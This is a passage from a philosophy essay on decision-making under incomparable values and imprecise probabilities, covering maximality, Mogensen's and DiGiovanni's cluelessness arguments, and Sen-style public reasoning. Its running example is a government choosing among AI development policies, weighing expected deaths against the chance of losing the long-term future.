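Rejecting Premise 4 or 5 would not help much. Premise 4 adds only a little to the assumptions of the small-improvement test. The case of the artist and the banker is ordinary, even if one might refuse to rank worlds with two civilizations.

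Premise 3 is easier to question in the case of the planets. If one civilization loses its future, it may become much more important for the other to keep its own. Takeovers on both planets might then be worse than a takeover on one and a war on the other, even though a single takeover and a single war are incomparable. But Tarsney and colleagues need only one case with the right structure, so a defender who relies on this reply must find a similar reason to question the premise in every case, including that of two strangers choosing careers.

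Some people already have reasons to reject Premise 2. Egalitarians may care about how equal the final outcome is, not only how equal people's chances are. Others may think it especially bad for very many people to die at once. The second gamble could kill almost four billion people, whereas the first would certainly kill two billion. This difference is irrelevant under Premise 2 because only each person's prospects matter.

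Rejecting this principle has a serious drawback, since we would have to say that a gamble can be better for some people, worse for nobody and still not better overall. Tarsney and colleagues observe that the usual reasons for rejecting it have nothing to do with incompleteness. Concern about equality doesn't even support rejecting it in the planetary case, because the second gamble treats the two planets almost exactly alike.

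Tarsney and colleagues think defenders of incompleteness would most naturally reject Premise 1. They suggest replacing it with a weaker principle: one gamble is better than another only if, under every admissible completion of the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The relevant outcomes may differ between completions. In the planetary case, a war and a takeover are worse than wars on both planets at weights above 1.99, and worse than takeovers on both at weights below 2. Similarly, at every weight either Proceed or Delay is better than Short delay.

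This reply suits those who think incomparability is vagueness, since they already accept that one of the options can definitely be better even when it is indefinite which one. It is harder to accept for those who believe in strict incomparability. They think every completion misrepresents the ranking, so they need another reason to give completions this role. They could say that an overall ranking only summarizes how things go for each person, so comparing overall rankings can miss something that matters to everyone affected.

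Competitiveness implies a version of negative dominance for choices, so rejecting negative dominance also means giving up Competitiveness. A defender of incompleteness who accepts the other premises therefore cannot answer this argument with the approach that Schoenfield and Bales and colleagues recommend, which is to judge gambles state by state.

Even people who think every outcome is comparable have to restrict Premise 1 or Premise 2 somewhere. Tarsney and colleagues describe a gamble with infinitely many possible states. In the first, one person has a bad life. In the second, that person has a good life, but two more people exist with bad lives. In the third, those three people have good lives and four more have bad ones, and so on. If each good life counts as 1 and each bad life as −1, the total is −1 in every state. Yet with suitable probabilities, each person has a two-thirds chance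 of a good life if they exist.

Reversing the gamble makes every good life bad and every bad life good. The total is then 1 in every state, but everyone has only a one-third chance of a good life if they exist. Premise 2 implies that the first gamble is better. On the total view, Premise 1 implies that it is not, because every outcome of the first gamble is worse than every outcome of the second. The total view ranks all these outcomes completely, so incompleteness does not cause the conflict. The conflict makes it harder to treat both principles as more certain than the incomparability they are supposed to disprove, though it doesn't show that negative dominance fails in finite cases.

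## Whether maximality permits too much

When w can be anywhere from 0 to 50, maximality still excludes two of the five AI policies, Arms race and Proceed without safeguards. This is possible because the example gives each policy an exact chance of losing the future. Real evidence about the long run is much weaker, and if the set of probabilities has to reflect that weakness, maximality may exclude almost nothing.

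### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, starts from a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated bed nets. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it did as much good as saving a young child's life for every $757 to $3,197 it spent. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their time and money, think the choice is obvious. Mogensen argues that it is not, given three premises:

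1. *Long-run effects dominate.* On any reasonable probability assignment, almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible effects on the distant future.
2. *The evidence supports only a wide set of probabilities.* The set includes some assignments on which Make-A-Wish does more good.
3. *Maximality.* A donor should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment in the set.

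It follows that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse.

Premise 1 depends on the size of the future. If 10^16 people could still be born and each life counts equally, saving one child does as much good as lowering the chance of extinction by one in 10^16. A donation could easily raise or lower the chance of extinction by more than that.

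Nobody knows whether distributing bed nets would raise or lower the risk of extinction. Children who survive malaria add to the population, but parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer, and studies differ on how far the second effect offsets the first. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up innovation, and either could affect the risk of extinction. Mogensen thinks that a precise probability would hide how little we know about these effects.

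He admits that he cannot prove the set must be wide enough for Premise 2. The set doesn't always have to include every chance that the evidence leaves open, as an example from the philosopher James Joyce shows. Someone draws a coin with a black side and a grey side from an urn. For every coin in the urn with a bias toward black, another has an equal bias toward grey. The drawn coin could have any bias, but the probability that it lands grey is exactly one half, so ignorance about how something works doesn't always require a wide set. We know of no such symmetry for bed nets, so Premise 2 is plausible, but it rests on intuition.

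E-admissibility gives the same answer as maximality when there are only two charities, but it may be stricter when there are more. Suppose a probability assignment ranks Make-A-Wish above bed nets because it makes population growth look very harmful. Family planning would then presumably do more good than either. If every assignment that ranks Make-A-Wish above bed nets ranks some such rival above both, Make-A-Wish is never best, so E-admissibility excludes it even if maximality does not, as with Short delay. Mogensen is not sure that suitable rivals exist, since a family planning program could have bad side effects.

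He expects similar trouble for efforts to reduce extinction risk, including the risk from AI, because we have little evidence that they work and cannot observe their long-run results. He claims only that we cannot rule out maximality, not that it is correct. He is still inclined to believe that effective altruists are right about where to give, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports this view without understating our ignorance.

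### From uncertainty to unawareness

A set of probabilities assumes that we can at least list the possible outcomes. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that we cannot. We can describe some outcomes only coarsely. "AI systems take over", for example, covers futures of very different value. Other outcomes have never occurred to anyone. DiGiovanni calls both problems unawareness and builds the following argument on them:

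1. To justify preferring one action on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason, and the actions are incomparable.
3. Our understanding is in fact that coarse for any pair of actions.

The conclusion is that impartial concern for consequences never justifies preferring one action to another.

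DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the consequences we are unaware of cancel out just because we don't know which way they point. When we discover a new danger, we also learn something about the dangers we have yet to discover, but it is unclear how much we should then change our estimates or in which direction.

DiGiovanni illustrates the argument with rough guesses about one program of AI safety research meant to make a takeover less likely. The guesses cover four kinds of future, on a scale where a future under AI control is worth between 0 and 1.

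| Future | Change in its probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI takeover | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent human control | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent human control | the remainder | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The changes must add up to zero, which fixes the remainder. The value of the program is the sum of each change multiplied by the value of that future. Suppose the program works as intended. It makes a takeover two percentage points less likely and benevolent human control one point more likely, while malevolent control gains 0.1 points and other futures gain 0.9. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the total is:

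−0.02(0.7) + 0.01(2) + 0.001(−0.2) + 0.009(0) = 0.0058

If benevolent human control is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122, so the program does harm even though it prevents takeovers as planned. The value could be that low if humans who kept control would do little good with the future.

The sign can also change if the program backfires, for example by making AI companies complacent or drawing people away from more useful work. Suppose the four futures are worth 0, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.5. If the program lowers the chance of takeover by half a percentage point, raises the chance of benevolent control by one point and lowers the chance of other futures by one point, its value is 0.0005. If it instead raises the chance of takeover by half a point and lowers the chance of other futures by two points, with the remaining changes the same, its value is −0.0045.

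All four combinations fall within the ranges. If the evidence excludes none of them and gives no way to weigh them against each other, the program is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. Averaging them would produce an answer, but DiGiovanni thinks any choice of weights would be arbitrary. The numbers are guesses, so they illustrate Premise 3 rather than support it. Someone confident that a takeover would destroy nearly everything of value can already reject the first reversal. If a takeover is worth 0.05, the program that works as intended is better than doing nothing even if benevolent human control is worth only 0.2.

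Doubts of this kind could undo even the easy comparisons among the five AI policies. Maximality excludes Proceed without safeguards when we assume that it has exactly a 15% chance of losing the future. Suppose we cannot rule out that safeguards backfire slightly, so that the chance of losing the future without them could be anywhere from 9% to 15%. At 9%, the expected loss is 1.2 + 0.09w, which is smaller than Proceed's at weights above 20. Maximality would then permit four of the five policies, including Proceed without safeguards, which almost nobody would defend. But the problem may be the set of probabilities rather than the rule. If we have good reason to think that safeguards reduce the risk, we should not include the 9%, and if we have none, it is less clear that the rule should exclude the policy.

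### A pause that might help or backfire

A critic of maximality proposed a simpler test in 2026. In it, the chance that an AI pause lowers existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential, is anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. Supporting the pause seems best at 0.65 and opposing it seems best at 0.45, so maximality permits supporting the pause, opposing it and doing nothing. The critic objects that the range leans toward the pause and that maximality discards this information because it depends only on the two ends.

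The verdict also depends on how much a pause would help or harm, which these numbers leave out. If a pause has probability p of lowering the risk by b percentage points and otherwise raises it by h points, the expected reduction is pb − (1 − p)h. The next table keeps b at 4 points and varies h.

| Harm if it backfires | Expected reduction at p = 0.45 | Expected reduction at p = 0.65 | Maximality |
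|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.7 | 1.9 | requires support |
| 4 points | −0.4 | 1.2 | permits all three |
| 8 points | −2.6 | −0.2 | requires opposition |

These results assume that supporting the pause makes it more likely, that opposing it makes it less likely, and that nothing else is at stake. Maximality permits all three responses only if the harm from a failed pause is between about 0.82 and 1.86 times the benefit from a successful one. The critic's example works if the harm and benefit are similar in size, but the probability range from 0.45 to 0.65 is not enough on its own to determine what maximality permits.

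The critic also suggests that a range like this leads to the same result as a precise probability of one half. But in the middle row, someone with a probability of exactly one half would think the three responses equally good, so any further advantage of the pause would be enough to favor it. Someone with the range would need an advantage worth at least 0.4 percentage points of risk before maximality required them to support the pause. The range therefore affects choices by making the person less responsive to further reasons, which is not the effect the critic wants.

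Doing nothing is the hardest of the three responses to defend. If supporting the pause raises its chances by as much as opposing it lowers them, doing nothing is best only at a probability of exactly 0.5, where all three tie. But if campaigning has costs, doing nothing is best for a narrow range of probabilities around that point, and E-admissibility also permits it.

### Narrower sets

The most direct response is that the sets of probability assignments are too wide. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend giving priority to the long-term future, don't think any reasonable set contains an assignment on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. If they are right, the work has positive expected value on every assignment in the set, and maximality favors it over an alternative that does little good. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how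 easily such work could backfire.

*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a short story that criticizes the unawareness argument, asks where cluelessness is supposed to begin. Each station is a decision, and passengers should get off before the train reaches a land where their preferences are arbitrary. At the first station, they must decide whether to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity. Almost everyone agrees not to press it, so it must be possible, at least sometimes, to have an impartial reason to prefer one action over another.

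At the second station, passengers can stop a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone. Stopping it could conceivably raise the risk of extinction later, because the attempt might have failed and left humanity more careful. That chance seems small enough to ignore, but it seems larger if the attackers are a group of bioengineers, and larger still if they are the leaders of nuclear states. When passengers are later asked to persuade a government to spend more on preventing nuclear proliferation, they also have to worry about distracting it from other dangers and provoking its rivals. One character always gets off before the first realistic decision but cannot say exactly where the border is.

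The early cases are easy partly because they specify most of the long-term consequences, so they don't show that we can compare any actions we actually face. They do challenge Premise 3 of the unawareness argument, which needs a reason to treat every realistic decision as a choice between incomparable options. DiGiovanni answers that we become clueless when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. We avoid this in everyday life because we understand the mechanisms and have often succeeded in similar situations. Neither is true of our attempts to improve the whole future, where new considerations have repeatedly reversed earlier conclusions.

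This is a reasonable test, but it has to be applied one decision at a time. Some actions may have features that help their benefits last. Education, for instance, makes people better at learning and at noticing and correcting mistakes, and people usually have strong motives to avoid disaster, which is some reason to expect its early benefits to outlast its harms. This reason is weaker for extinction, because the same abilities can speed up dangerous technology. Still, the argument's most sweeping conclusion covers every pair of actions, so one successful defense of this kind would refute it.

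This response is available for exchange rates but harder to carry out. The official would have to reject every weight below 10 to conclude that Delay is better than Proceed, or every weight above 10 to conclude that Proceed is better. Evidence could settle only part of this, and people who have thought carefully about population ethics still disagree about which trades between deaths and lost potential are acceptable. We therefore cannot assume that further thought would rule out every weight on one side of 10.

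### Degrees of justification

Other critics accept the wide set but deny that disagreement among its members rules out comparing the options. They object that maximality lets any single member block a ranking that all the others support. Suppose some people face a lifetime of torture, and the expected effect of an action is somewhere between adding a nanosecond of torture and preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing. The worst-case rule does even worse, because it requires doing nothing. Minimax regret favors the action.

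They also object to sudden changes in how options compare. If the expected benefit of an action runs from slightly below zero to a million, the action and doing nothing are incomparable. Very weak evidence could then raise the lower end to just above zero and make the action better than doing nothing. They find it strange that this evidence should matter so much when all the evidence that produced the upper end made no difference.

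One proposal from 2026 is to let justification come in degrees. If the lowest expected benefit of an action, compared with doing nothing, is L and the highest is H, with L below zero and H above it, the degree to which the action is better is:

D = (L + H) / (H − L)

D is 1 if the whole range is above zero and −1 if the whole range is below zero. In the torture case, D is almost exactly 1. For a pause that would either lower or raise risk by four points, L is −0.4 and H is 1.2, so D is 0.5 and the official has some reason to support the pause. If backfiring would instead raise risk by six points, the range would run from −1.5 to 0.5, and D would be −0.5. The proposal therefore also depends on the sizes of the possible changes in risk, which the pause example left out.

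A defender of maximality can reply that the members of the set have no weights. Each is one way of filling in what the evidence leaves open, so we cannot say that one side of the range has more support. If we find some members much less plausible than others, we should either leave them out, which narrows the set, or assign probabilities to the members, which makes the probabilities precise again.

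This reply treats plausibility as all or nothing, which is hard to believe when nobody can say exactly where the set ends. Probability assignments near the boundary are surely less plausible than those far inside it. But a vague boundary also makes D vague. If we know only that the lowest expected benefit is a fairly large negative number and the highest a fairly large positive one, we may be unable to tell whether D is positive or negative. Degrees of plausibility are most useful in lopsided cases such as the torture example, and the hard choices about the long-term future may not be lopsided.

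The proposal has a further problem when it compares two actions with each other rather than with doing nothing. It ranks them by the midpoints of their ranges, so adding the same unrelated prospect to both can reverse the ranking. Suppose four probability assignments give action A expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1, and give action B values of 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's range is −1 to 1 and B's is −2 to 0, so A is ahead. Now add to both a prospect worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 on the same four assignments. A's range becomes −2 to 0 and B's becomes −1 to 1, so B is ahead, although the difference between the two actions is unchanged on every assignment. We could avoid this by taking the midpoint of the differences instead, but then three actions can form a circle in which each is ahead of the next.

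When the exchange rate is imprecise, the proposal has the same weakness as minimax regret, which is that it needs a common scale for the valuations. This is because D, applied to the difference between two policies, favors the one with the smaller maximum regret. With w from 1 to 50, Delay is better than Proceed to degree 0.63 if losses are measured in present deaths, but Proceed is better than Delay to degree 0.84 if the same losses are measured in lost futures. The torture and pause examples avoid this difficulty because they involve only one kind of loss. The veto objection is also less persuasive for weights. An official who rejects a weight as extreme is making a judgment about value, and people who accept that weight can fairly object to a decision based on the midpoint of a range.

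### Setting aside what we cannot assess

A donor could instead set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest, which philosophers call bracketing. In one version, we ask whether an action would be better or worse for each person, ignore anyone for whom we cannot tell, and add up the remaining answers. A child who would otherwise die of malaria clearly benefits from a bed net. If we cannot tell how the net would affect anyone in the distant future, the donor should prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

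The result depends on how we divide the effects. If bed nets would clearly benefit some future people and clearly harm others, we cannot ignore these people one at a time, and we may be as clueless about the balance as before. We could set aside the whole group, but then we need a reason to consider groups rather than individuals.

DiGiovanni observes that people who accept bracketing should arguably give priority to causes with near-term benefits. If a government using bracketing could not tell whether Delay makes losing the future more or less likely, it would compare only expected deaths, which favor Proceed. It would choose as if w were 0, even if it thought that losing the future would be far worse than any number of present deaths.

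This response does not apply to imprecise valuations. In the original example, the official knows exactly how each policy affects both expected deaths and the chance of losing the future. Ignoring the chance of losing the future would favor Proceed and ignoring deaths would favor Delay, but the official has no more reason to ignore one than the other.

### Acting on other moral reasons

The last response is to accept that impartial concern for consequences often gives no guidance. DiGiovanni stresses that what we do can still matter, since we also have reasons to be honest and compassionate that don't depend on the total consequences. A donor could give to the Against Malaria Foundation out of compassion for children at risk of malaria, without claiming to know that the donation will make the world better overall.

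Some critics reply that cluelessness should not change what anyone does, because if the argument for it is right, impartial concern permits everything, and we may as well act as if it is wrong and follow our best estimate. This reply works only if no other values are at stake. Suppose an official's best estimate favors lying to the public to reduce the chance of a takeover. If the estimate is no guide to the consequences, the official has a strong reason not to lie and no opposing reason. Someone unsure whether the argument succeeds still has to decide how much an uncertain calculation can justify. The reply is even weaker when valuations are imprecise, because an official who acts as if there were a correct exchange rate still has to choose one.

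Officials can also rely on other moral reasons when valuations are imprecise, because it does not matter why the consequences failed to settle the choice. But if they use these reasons only to choose among maximal policies, they can violate contraction consistency, as happened with cost in Herlitz's two-step model. A fixed constraint avoids this problem. For example, a government that refuses to deceive its citizens rules out every deceptive policy before applying maximality, whatever the other options are. Removing another option then cannot make a permitted policy impermissible.

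Some moral reasons also overlap with the losses already counted. A duty not to kill counts against a pause whose enforcement could start a war, but Delay's expected loss already includes the deaths from that war. The official can treat killing as worse than failing to prevent a death, but would then need to say how much worse, or forbid killing whatever the consequences.

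## Public reasoning without a single quantity to maximize

An official with an imprecise valuation accepts every weight from 0 to 50. A public can disagree over the same range even if every citizen is certain of one weight. Suppose half of a country's citizens are sure that only present deaths matter, so they set w at 0. The other half are sure that losing the long-term future would be as bad as 50 billion deaths. The country as a whole cannot rank all five AI policies, even though each citizen can.

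Sen argues that public argument can guide decisions without ranking every pair of options. A social judgment starts from the partial rankings that people can defend after listening to others and trying to be objective. Discussion may bring these rankings closer together. If everyone involved then accepts a ranking of two options, that ranking has special standing, while other pairs stay unranked. In his example, Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could agree firmly that slavery had to end without sharing an idea of the perfect society. Smith would probably have given markets a larger role after abolition than Wollstonecraft would.

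Sen contrasts this with the theory of John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Rawls's theory requires them to agree on one set of principles, so partial agreement would not be enough. Sen doubts they would agree, because people who have put aside their own interests may still give different weights to liberty and economic equality. Many actual decisions, however, require only partial agreement.

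### What the two groups agree on

The two groups of citizens rank the five policies as follows.

| Policy | Rank at w = 0 | Rank at w = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1st | 3rd |
| Delay | 4th | 1st |
| Short delay | 3rd | 2nd |
| Proceed without safeguards | 2nd | 4th |
| Arms race | 5th | 5th |

Both groups rank Arms race last and Proceed without safeguards below Proceed. They can therefore agree to reject these two policies, even for different reasons, and anyone with a weight between 0 and 50 would reject them too. Citizens at w = 0 object that an arms race would cause five times as many expected deaths as Proceed, while citizens at w = 50 care more that it doubles the chance of losing the future. The groups still disagree about Proceed and Delay.

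Citizens agree in rejecting Proceed without safeguards, but those at w = 0 rank it second, above any pause, and reject it only because Proceed is available.

People can also agree to reject a policy that is best in one respect. Suppose someone proposes a Forcible ban, which means attacking other countries' data centers and has an expected loss of 4.2 + 0.04w. Its 4% chance of losing the future is the lowest of any policy. But its expected loss is 4.2 at w = 0, compared with 1.5 for Delay, and 6.2 at w = 50, compared with 4.0. Both groups therefore prefer Delay, and only someone with w above 270 would prefer the ban.

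### Averages and votes

The country could instead average its citizens' weights. The average here is 25, at which Delay has the smallest expected loss, so citizens at w = 50 get their first choice and citizens at w = 0 get their fourth. This result depends on group sizes, since Delay wins only if more than a fifth of citizens are at 50. Averaging also gives citizens a reason to exaggerate. If one citizen in a hundred claimed a weight of 2,000 and the rest were at 0, the average would be 20 and Delay would win.

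Even the wording of the question can change which option the average favors. Suppose the two groups put w at 1 and 50. The average is 25.5, which favors Delay. If the survey instead asked how many lost futures would be as bad as a billion deaths, the same citizens would answer 1 and 0.02. Those answers average 0.51, which corresponds to a w of about 2 and favors Proceed.

Voting on the policies avoids both the exaggeration and the dependence on wording, because a ballot records only how a citizen ranks the options. But if the groups are almost equal in size, a few people changing sides will change the policy. The agreed partial ordering stays the same whatever the size of the groups, as long as both views remain.

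Majority votes can also produce a cycle. *The Aim of a Theory of Justice* (Boot, 2011) gives an example with three parties choosing between societies that favor need, utility or liberty. The first party ranks them need, utility, liberty; the second ranks them liberty, need, utility; and the third ranks them utility, liberty, need. Two of the three parties then prefer need to utility, two prefer utility to liberty, and two prefer liberty to need.

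Majority preferences cannot go in a circle if citizens disagree only about the weight w. For any two AI policies that they disagree about, everyone whose weight is above a certain value prefers one policy, and everyone whose weight is below it prefers the other. If the number of voters is odd, the majority therefore always agrees with the citizen whose weight is the median. Circles are possible if people also disagree about something else, such as the probabilities or the value of civil liberties.

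*Aggregating out of Indeterminacy* argues that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual rankings into a collective one, can settle questions that public justification leaves open. When citizens disagree only about w, a vote will produce an answer. The country proceeds if the middle voter sets w at 9 and delays if that voter sets it at 11. But a citizen who asks why 9 is the right weight can be told only that half the voters want a higher weight and half want a lower one.

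### Whether comparison needs a complete theory

Boot raises that problem as part of a broader objection to Sen. To compare two things, we need to know in what respect we are comparing them. Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn, but the Matterhorn may be harder to climb. If several criteria matter, we also need to know how to combine them. Rawls's theory gives priority to basic liberties, then fair equality of opportunity, then the position of the worst-off. Boot argues that we need the same combined standard to identify the ideal society and to rank imperfect ones, so Sen cannot discard the theory and keep the comparisons. On this view, the citizens cannot compare Proceed with Delay until they settle how to combine deaths and lost potential.

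Boot allows for two exceptions. One is dominance, where one option is better than another on every criterion, as Proceed is better than Arms race. The other is intersection, where people who weigh the criteria differently still rank two options the same way, as they do in preferring Delay to Forcible ban. Boot argues that these cases contain no disagreement for public reasoning to resolve, and that they often don't arise in a pluralistic society.

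Sen has a good reply to the first of these points. People may not know they agree until they have argued. Citizens at w = 50 might support Forcible ban because it is the safest policy for the future, and change their minds only when someone shows them how many lives would be lost under it. Public argument would then have produced agreement without changing anyone's weight.

Boot's other point is harder to answer, because the partial ordering doesn't help the country choose between Proceed and Delay, where it most needs help. But a complete theory probably wouldn't help either. Boot concedes that some demands of justice may resist ranking because neither is definitely stronger. Boot's *Problems of Incommensurability* goes further and argues that no determinate, impartial weights exist in such cases. If that is true of deaths and lost potential, a theory that supplied a value for w would give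 the country a decision without the justification that Boot wants. Sen can leave the two policies unranked and accept either one.

### Reasons that a public creates

Herlitz and Sadek (2021), in *Social Choice, Nondeterminacy, and Public Reasoning*, think society can do more than accept either option. They start with independent criteria, such as religious freedom or priority for the worse off, whose authority does not depend on what people happen to want. These criteria can eliminate some options. If they don't determine a choice among the rest, they can't justify one, so society must deliberate in public to generate new reasons for ranking the remaining options. The attitudes of the people affected can therefore influence the choice, but they can't override the criteria.

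In *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, Herlitz (2023) develops a similar idea for healthcare budgets. Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in perfect health as 1 and a year at half that quality as 0.5. Suppose a health service can either cure ten people of cancer, for a gain of 300 QALYs, or give 11,000 people devices that help prevent nearsightedness, for a gain of 330. Maximizing QALYs would favor the devices. That seems wrong, so Herlitz concludes that patients' needs must count alongside the total benefit.

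These two values can conflict without either taking priority. In Herlitz's example, one budget produces 30,000 QALYs and scores 0.5 on a scale of how well it meets the most serious needs. Another produces 20,000 QALYs and scores 0.7. Neither seems better, and adding one QALY to the first budget would not change that. Herlitz expects such cases to be common, because planners can easily discard the bad budgets and are then left with many good ones with different strengths.

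Herlitz's solution is a two-step model whose secondary criterion is a collective commitment, such as solidarity with the weak or reward for merit. The second step adapts Chang's idea that when existing reasons don't settle a choice, people can create new ones by making a commitment. One person who did this for a whole society would be a dictator. Herlitz also distrusts appeals to a "general will", because officials could use them to impose their own opinions. Citizens therefore have to make the commitment knowingly through democratic institutions, and an ordinary general election is not specific enough to count.

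In the AI case, the independent criteria are expected deaths and the chance of losing the future, and together they rule out Arms race and Proceed without safeguards. A commitment to people who are ill now would then favor Proceed, while a commitment to leave later generations in control of their own future would favor Delay. Herlitz requires any secondary criterion to keep choices consistent across different sets of options, so the commitment should specify how to weigh the losses already counted. For example, the country could commit to treating the loss of the future as at least as bad as 15 billion present deaths. Delay would then be better than both Proceed and Short delay at every weight the commitment allows, without anyone having to name an exact exchange rate.

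Because the commitment sets a precedent, it gives the minority a protection that a vote on a single policy does not. If the majority later wanted to abandon a costly safety measure that the 15 billion figure supported, its opponents could hold it to the figure. The commitment is still partly like a vote, though, and citizens at w = 0 who opposed it may feel that the majority committed itself and not them.

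### Who should deliberate

Many governments now ask small groups of randomly chosen citizens to deliberate on difficult policies. In *Incommensurability and democratic deliberation in bioethics*, Eyal (2024) denies that conflicts between values justify using democratic deliberation for health policy. In *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation*, Eyal (2026) raises the practical concern that good deliberation is expensive, so the groups have to be small, and small groups are unreliable evidence of what the public would think. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had 150 members and cost more than €6 million. Even with perfectly random selection, a vote among 150 people has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a 55–45 split is weak evidence of which side the country would favor.

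This objection is strongest against treating a group's vote as the will of the people. It matters less if the group's task is to find reasons, and Eyal accepts that such groups occasionally have good ideas. But 150 people cannot make a commitment for a whole nation, so their proposals would commit the nation only if a more representative institution adopted them.

Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, would leave "big" questions to parliaments. Elected politicians must answer to voters and consider trade-offs across all areas of policy, and their parties can build coalitions that keep a policy in place. An exchange rate between billions of deaths and the long-term future is surely a big question. A lasting coalition is especially valuable here because lifting a pause and then reimposing it can be worse than keeping it.

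### Which views are reasonable

A commission that decided which views to admit could determine the policy by itself, by excluding every weight above 10 or every weight below 10. People who lost the argument about policy could reopen it by arguing about who is reasonable.

Sen's requirement of impartiality applies to reasons more than to conclusions. He quotes a character in Shakespeare's *King John* who plans to condemn the rich while he is poor and beggars once he is rich. Similarly, an AI investor who sets w at 0 to protect a share price has given no ethical reason for that choice. A philosopher may set w at 0 because people who never exist cannot be worse off, and that reason is impartial whether or not it is correct. A commission should therefore exclude a weight only if no impartial argument for it survives criticism.

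This test will probably leave a wide range. Boot cites Erik Nord's study of how people weigh the severity of an illness against the benefit of treating it. Equally rational and well-informed people gave weights that differed by a factor of up to 70. There is no reason to expect closer agreement about the long-term future, where people have much less experience to draw on.

### Whether one extreme view can block agreement

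If a ranking requires everyone's agreement, one person can prevent it. Very high weights don't remove any agreement here, because they give the same ranking of the original five policies as a weight of 50, but negative weights can. Suppose one citizen expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness and sets w at −5. With that weight, the expected loss is 0.45 under Proceed without safeguards and 0.50 under Proceed, so the country no longer agrees that Proceed is better.

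The citizen at −5 cannot impose a policy this way but can keep "Proceed without safeguards" on the list, which is bad enough. Excluding the citizen's view as unreasonable would be hasty, because pessimism about the future can be impartial and carefully argued.

The country could instead accept any ranking that nearly everyone shares. With five policies, requiring the support of more than four-fifths of citizens also rules out circles. A circle would have at most five steps, and fewer than a fifth of citizens would reject each one, so at least one citizen would have to accept them all. No one with a consistent ranking can do that. More policies would require a higher threshold.

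With this solution, the country can no longer claim that nobody with a defensible view objects. The pessimists are outvoted, though they are a much smaller minority than the losers of a vote between Proceed and Delay would be. That seems acceptable in order to reject Proceed without safeguards, provided the country admits that it has overruled them.

### People who do not exist yet

Most people with a stake in the long-term future are not yet alive to argue or vote. This is a serious problem for averages and votes, which depend on how many living people hold each view. It is less serious for an agreed partial ordering, where a defensible view counts even if few people hold it. If 99% of citizens were at w = 0 and 1% were at w = 50, a unanimity rule would still leave Proceed and Delay unranked. If only four-fifths had to agree, the 1% could no longer prevent a ranking, so a country that relaxes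 unanimity to deal with pessimists may also override the few who speak for future generations.

Sen's approach can at least bring in people outside the electorate. He borrows Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who helps us examine our own views from a distance. He also applies public reasoning to problems that cross national borders. We can extend this across time by asking how a policy would look to someone living centuries from now.

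Choosing a commitment is harder, because only living people can make one. A parliament could appoint a trustee for future generations, but it would have to decide how many votes the trustee gets. If votes were proportional to the 10^16 people who might live, the trustee would decide everything. Choosing a smaller number would in effect be a judgment about w. Citizens who set w = 0 would object to giving the trustee any votes, because they deny that people who may never exist have a claim to be born.

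A trustee with no vote could still have the right to present arguments and require a public answer. The trustee would need some expertise. Hutton Ferris and Kniess consider hospital rules on antibiotics, where using the drugs now can make future infections harder to treat. They expect experts to explain the ethics of discounting such future harms better than randomly chosen citizens would.

### What the losing side is owed

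If the country adopts Delay, some people will die of diseases that faster progress might have cured. If their families ask why the government chose this policy, it cannot truthfully answer that Delay was better than Proceed.

Boot thinks this is a serious defect in Sen's view. Suppose a thousand patients have the same disease and the budget can treat only half of them. Five hundred have a serious form and would gain one QALY each, while the others have a milder form and would gain two each. If neither group has the stronger claim, treating either one is only partly justified, because the reason for choosing it does not outweigh the reason for choosing the other. Boot calls this missing justification an "ethical deficit". It matters little when someone chooses between cheeses, but a judge cannot treat two valid claims of justice that way. Herlitz similarly argues that a decision affecting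 many people needs legitimacy, and that a maximal option provides less of it than an optimal one.

Boot also rejects coin tosses, because they replace reasoning with chance, and majority rule, because the stronger side could override minorities with valid claims. But on Boot's own account, reasoning has already failed to settle the choice between the claims. Rejecting every procedure would not remove the deficit, since someone would still go untreated. With a fair procedure, the government can at least show that it did not simply favor its friends, even though it cannot show that the chosen group had the stronger claim.

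Compromise has the same difficulty. *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values* (Boot, 2020) defines a principled compromise as a rational way of balancing conflicting values, for instance by weighting them. Without an agreed weight, the government would struggle to say why a short delay, which looks like a compromise between the two groups, should last one year instead of three.

To handle similar disputes about healthcare, Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed a procedure called accountability for reasonableness. As Hutton Ferris and Kniess describe it, decision-makers must publish their reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would recognize as relevant, and allow challenges. The procedure also requires regulation to ensure that they do all this. It aims to let people who lose accept the authority behind a decision even if they disagree with it.

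When the government publishes its reasons for the AI decision, it should report each policy's expected deaths and its chance of losing the future as separate figures. Citizens could then apply their own weights, whereas a single score would hide the weight the government had used. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, suggests replacing one-dimensional measures when costs or benefits are incommensurable.

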